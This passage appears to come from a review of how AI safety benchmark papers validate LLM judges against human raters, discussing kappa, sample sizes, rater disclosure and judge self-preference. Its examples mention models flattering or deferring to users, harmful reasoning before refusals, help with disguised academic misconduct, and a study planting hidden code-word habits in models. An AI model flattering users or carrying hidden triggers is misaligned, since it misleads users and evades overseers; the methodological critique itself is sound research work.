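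| Huang and colleagues, second study | 87%, kappa 0.73 | 82%, kappa 0.65 | Compared the judge with each rater separately |
| Meguimtsop and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa 0.88 | Kappa 0.86 | Used a consensus label; method not in the main text |
| Li and colleagues | Kappa 0.62 for reasoning, 0.68 for answers | Kappa 0.71 for reasoning, 0.74 for answers | Compared raters and judges in pairs |
| Deng and colleagues | Not found | 90% for safety, 88% for helpfulness | Inspected disagreements case by case |

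We found no confidence intervals for any of these figures, which matters because several of the samples are small. In the first study by Huang and colleagues, two people labelled each of 90 responses, so their kappa of 0.76 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.90. The judge's 0.71 is well within that interval, so the study can't show whether the judge is slightly worse or better than a person.

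The reader also found no statement in any of the six papers that the authors had released each rater's label for each item. All six papers supply code or data, which may include these labels. If so, the authors could state where to find them in one sentence.

### Three authors and 150 responses

Eshuijs and colleagues give one of the clearest accounts of the six. The three authors each rated 50 responses from each of three simulated settings: life coaching for people with problems such as substance abuse, general chatbot advice about risky behaviour, and answers to political questions. They saw only the user's message and the response, and scored harm from 1 to 5 using the same definitions as the judge.

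The authors also report that they made responses from the last part of training three times as likely to be sampled, to get a wider range of scores. They disclose that a programming bug let in eight responses of a kind they had meant to exclude, and explain why they kept them.

The alpha of 0.81 compares one rater with the mean of the other two, which raises agreement. The average rank correlation on the same comparison was 0.82, which implies a correlation of about 0.77 between two individual raters. That is still good agreement, but a reader could easily mistake the published figures for agreement between individuals.

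Results for each setting are more informative than the overall figure. The judge's alpha was 0.84 for political questions but 0.64 for general advice, where people reached 0.80. For general advice, the judge's average harm score was 2.5 and the raters' was 3.3. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore warn readers not to treat the judge's scores as a measure of how safe the responses are. They also note that combining the three settings raises alpha because it widens the range of scores.

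Their published result, however, is the judge's harm score for responses to simulated users who reward harmful encouragement, minus its score for responses to simulated users who prefer sound advice. They argue that the judge's leniency cancels out, since it would lower both scores by the same amount.

The validation sample can hardly test that argument. It contains 142 responses to users who reward encouragement and only eight to the others, which were included because of the bug. Suppose people would give the two groups average scores of 4 and 1, a gap of 3. If the judge is lenient only towards harmful advice, it might give 3 and 1, a gap of 2. This error would understate the harm, and it could distort the paper's comparison of small and large models if one size's harmful advice is harder for the judge to detect.

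Sampling more responses to the second group would settle the question. The three authors produced 450 ratings for this check, so even doubling the work would be manageable.

### One rater and 105 responses

Gupta and Tanwisuth used one rater, which would normally be a weak basis for a large study, but they disclose enough for readers to see which of their results the ratings support. Their judge sorted about 2.5 million responses into six categories, including compliance, refusal, clarification and safe help, which covers responses that limit unsafe assistance and offer a safer alternative.

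The rater practised on 30 responses and then labelled 105 others without AI help. For each one, the rater recorded a confidence score, an excerpt that supported the label and a short explanation. The rater and the judge chose the same category for 72 of the 105, or 69%. The 95% interval is about 59% to 77%.

The breakdown by category shows where the problem lies:

| Rater's label | Responses | Judge chose the same label |
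|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarification | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Treating quoted text as data, not instructions | 4 | 0 |

The paper's main result is that system prompts mostly changed how willing models were to refuse, with smaller and less consistent effects on how well refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. This result depends only on whether each response was a refusal, so the six categories reduce to two. The published counts and descriptions of the disagreements imply that the rater and judge agreed on that distinction for 91 to 95 of the 105 responses, with a kappa between 0.64 and 0.72. The check therefore supports the main result better than the 69% agreement suggests, although the judge labeled 25 to 29 responses as refusals and the rater labeled 21.

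A secondary result has much less support. Gupta and Tanwisuth report that prompts asking for safe help raised the share of safe-help responses from 2.8% to 6.8%, but that finding depends on a category in which the judge matched the rater on only five of 27 responses.

The rater may have been wrong about some of the 27. The judge chose compliance in 15 of them. The authors reviewed these 15 and found that seven gave information without any visible refusal or limit, so the rubric didn't clearly support the rater's label. Five met the definition of safe help. The other three were hard to classify without the user's request, which neither the rater nor the judge could see. Hiding the request prevented the rater and the judge from guessing what the researchers expected, but it also removed evidence they needed.

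The paper reports that this review was done with AI assistance. It keeps the original labels, so the review did not raise the published agreement rate. It also does not present 69% as the judge's accuracy, because a second person might have applied the rubric differently.

A more serious limitation is that all 105 responses the rater checked came from three proprietary models, which produced fewer than 11,000 of the roughly 2.5 million responses. No human directly checked responses from the other ten models. Gupta and Tanwisuth disclose this too, but a reader who saw only the kappa would have no reason to suspect it.

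### A second study of the same judge

Huang and colleagues show why one overall agreement figure isn't enough. Their benchmark checks nine kinds of behaviour, and their first study combined all nine. Because some of the nine contributed few responses, the researchers ran a second study with 20 responses for each. These are four of the results:

| Behaviour | Agreement between people | Main judge's agreement with people |
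|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal details | 95% | 98% |
| Imitating human speech | 75% | 83% |
| Deferring to the user | 80% | 70% |
| Flattery | 90% | 70% |

The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, recognised invented personal details about as well as people did. It was much less reliable at recognising flattery, even though people mostly agreed about it. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 20 responses per behaviour, but the two other judges also did poorly on flattery, matching people on 65% of comparisons.

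These differences affect the results. Flattery is one of the most common violations in the benchmark, with an average rate of 54% across 26 models. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th when the researchers tested longer conversations instead of single replies. They attribute this mainly to more flattery and more imitation of human speech. But the judge matched people poorly on flattery, and people often disagreed with each other about imitation of human speech. The fall in rank may be real, but it depends on two of the less reliable labels.

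The researchers also had judges from two other companies score the same responses. All three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96, but they differed more on how often the models broke the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 29% of checks according to Claude Opus 4.6 and in 41% according to GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people more often than GPT-5.4 did, but it comes from the same company as the model it was judging.

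Huang and colleagues estimate that this shared origin could account for a difference of about four percentage points. They also disclose that they revised the rubric until Claude Opus 4.6 applied it as they intended, so the wording may suit that judge better than the others. Their evidence supports the ranking of models much better than it supports any single violation rate.

### Eighty texts and 1,600 scores

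Three people scored 80 texts, a mix of reasoning traces and final answers, from 1 to 5 on each of 20 safety principles in *Chain of Risk*. The paper describes the result as 1,600 scoring samples. Each rater did give 1,600 scores, but they aren't 1,600 independent tests of the judges.

Many of the scores are easy to give. A recipe for poison, for example, is clearly relevant to physical harm but not to election interference or software piracy. Raters who give the lowest score to every irrelevant principle will agree on most of the 20 scores for that text, even if they disagree about physical harm. This probably helps explain why people gave exactly the same score more than 80% of the time. Kappa for whether a score reached 4, the threshold for "unsafe", was lower, at 0.62 for reasoning and 0.68 for answers.

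The published failure rates use yet another unit, the whole text, which counts as unsafe if at least one of its 20 scores is 4 or higher. If the judges wrongly gave such a score on 1% of the principles for safe texts, and these errors were independent, they would call about 18% of safe texts unsafe, because each text has 20 scores. Checking the published figure would require comparing people's and judges' decisions about whether each whole text was unsafe.

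The paper also reports that reasoning traces were more harmful on average than final answers for all 15 models tested. The largest difference was 0.028 points on the five-point scale. If the judges scored one of the 20 principles half a point too high on every trace, that would add 0.025 to the difference. Such a bias is plausible because reasoning traces are longer and messier than answers. The validation reports correlation and agreement for each stage, but both can be high even if the judges are slightly stricter with one stage than the other. Comparing average human scores for the two stages would be a more direct check.

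The examples of harmful reasoning followed by a polite refusal don't depend on such small differences. In one, a model considered how to poison someone's food and avoid detection before declining to help. Readers can see for themselves that the refusal does not make the reasoning harmless. The validation problem concerns how often this happens and which models do it most.

### High agreement, few details about the raters

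Meguimtsop and colleagues had by far the largest human-labelled sample, with three people labelling 1,000 of 21,600 responses, and they report the highest agreement between raters. Their raters decided whether a model had helped with misconduct or refused, which is usually easier than deciding whether it was deceptive.

The main text gives one agreement figure for all 1,000 responses, but the headline result covers only requests for misconduct that the researchers disguised as ordinary academic work. Models failed to refuse these requests 72% of the time on average. Responses to them are probably the hardest to label, because an answer may mix legitimate writing advice with help in hiding a problem. The raters' research experience also matters for these labels. Agreement on the disguised requests alone would be a better indication of how reliable the 72% figure is than agreement on the whole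 sample.

The same paper reports a Gwet's AC1 of 0.894 for rater agreement on whether its harmless comparison prompts really were harmless. If nearly all of them were, a high AC1 is weak evidence that the raters agreed on which ones were not.

Deng and colleagues give fewer details about their raters but describe their sample more fully. They drew 300 conversations at random from their main results and published the number on which the judge and raters agreed, so readers can estimate some of the missing figures. On average, the judge labeled 57% of conversations safe. If the raters labeled a similar share safe, 90% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.79, and a judge that called everything safe would have matched the raters only about 57% of the time.

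However, the 90% agreement rate was calculated after someone had inspected the disagreements, which can raise agreement. The paper describes the work as an audit of the judge's decisions, and the reader found no statement that people chose their labels before seeing the judge's. Seeing the judge's labels first can also raise agreement.

*DailySafe* used Claude Opus 5.5 as its judge and also tested it as one of 16 models. The model gave itself the highest average safety score, 92.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Sol at 92.5%. The difference is far too small to matter, but readers will want to know whether a judge favours its own answers. The 300 conversations, about 19 per model, are too few to detect a modest bias.

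Meguimtsop and colleagues tested for this bias with a second judge. The measured refusal rate for OpenAI's models was about one percentage point higher with GPT-5.5 as the judge than with Claude Opus 4.7. This comparison can detect a difference between judges, but only human labels can show which one is right.

### Studies that need fewer human judgments

Some researchers reduce their dependence on raters by choosing questions with known answers. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained models to have hidden habits, such as answering in French after a code word, and then tested whether the models could describe them. An LLM judge compared each description with the planted habit, though it could still make mistakes.

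In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) measured how often models went ahead with a task in a subject they were weak in and got it wrong. This failure rate fell from 60% when models decided for themselves whether to proceed to 14% when an outside system decided using their past scores. Counting these failures requires an answer key and a record of what the model did, but no judgment about what it intended.

This approach supports a narrower claim, because a planted habit may be easier to find than one that emerges from ordinary training, and an overconfident mistake is not a lie. But a laboratory that can't afford several expert raters may be better off answering a narrower question well.

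### What two laboratories disclosed in 2022

Laboratories have sometimes described their raters in detail. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, is a useful standard for comparison. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the platform Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. The paper explains the screening test, reproduces instructions given to the contractors and summarises a voluntary demographic survey, which 19 of them answered.

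"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback," OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that the raters who supplied training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A separate group, whose labels were not used for training, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Guessing between two responses would produce 50% agreement, so 72.6% corresponds to a chance-corrected coefficient of about 0.45. The paper discloses that only one contractor labelled most comparisons, to save money. OpenAI did not release the comparisons, so outsiders can't investigate the disagreements.

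Anthropic was more open with its data and reported lower agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which gives a coefficient of 0.26 on the same simple assumption. The researchers had largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which may explain part of the disagreement.

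Anthropic published the preference data, which other researchers have used widely. Each record contains the response the worker chose and the one the worker rejected, but no identifier for the worker. OpenAI described its raters well but withheld their choices. A laboratory that described its raters as well as OpenAI did and released their choices as Anthropic did would have met much of the minimum list four years ago.

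### Clinicians' ratings of sensitive conversations

More recent laboratory reports include ratings from specialists. The GPT-5 system card describes the raters in its violent-attack comparison in a sentence or two, which cover several items on the minimum list without revealing anything hazardous.

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*, a report on conversations involving psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, or emotional reliance on AI. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and judged whether each was desirable. OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than the older model GPT-4o, depending on the subject.

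The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI called their reliability "fair" and acknowledged that experts sometimes disagree about the best response. This disclosure is valuable because readers might otherwise assume that clinicians would nearly always agree.

The 71% to 77% range is observed agreement, so its meaning depends on how often clinicians called a response undesirable. If they did so half the time, the range corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they did so 20% of the time, kappa is only 0.09 to 0.28, and one clinician's objection would be a poor guide to whether another would object to the same response.

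Disagreement between clinicians doesn't necessarily undermine the reported improvement, because random mistakes would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose 40% of GPT-4o's responses and 16% of GPT-5's were truly undesirable, a decrease of 60%. If each clinician misjudged a random 15% of responses, two clinicians would agree about 75% of the time, which is within the reported range. They would call 43% of GPT-4o's responses and 26% of GPT-5's undesirable, a measured decrease of 39%.

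Systematic mistakes could make the newer model's improvement look larger. If the newer model recommended professional help more often, and some clinicians approved of any response that did so, they might overlook other faults in its answers. Clinicians may also disagree because they trained in different schools of therapy, in which case no single rate of undesirable responses would be correct. A table of the clinicians' labels for each subject and model, with a sample of their reasons, would help readers distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI could publish it without releasing any of the conversations.
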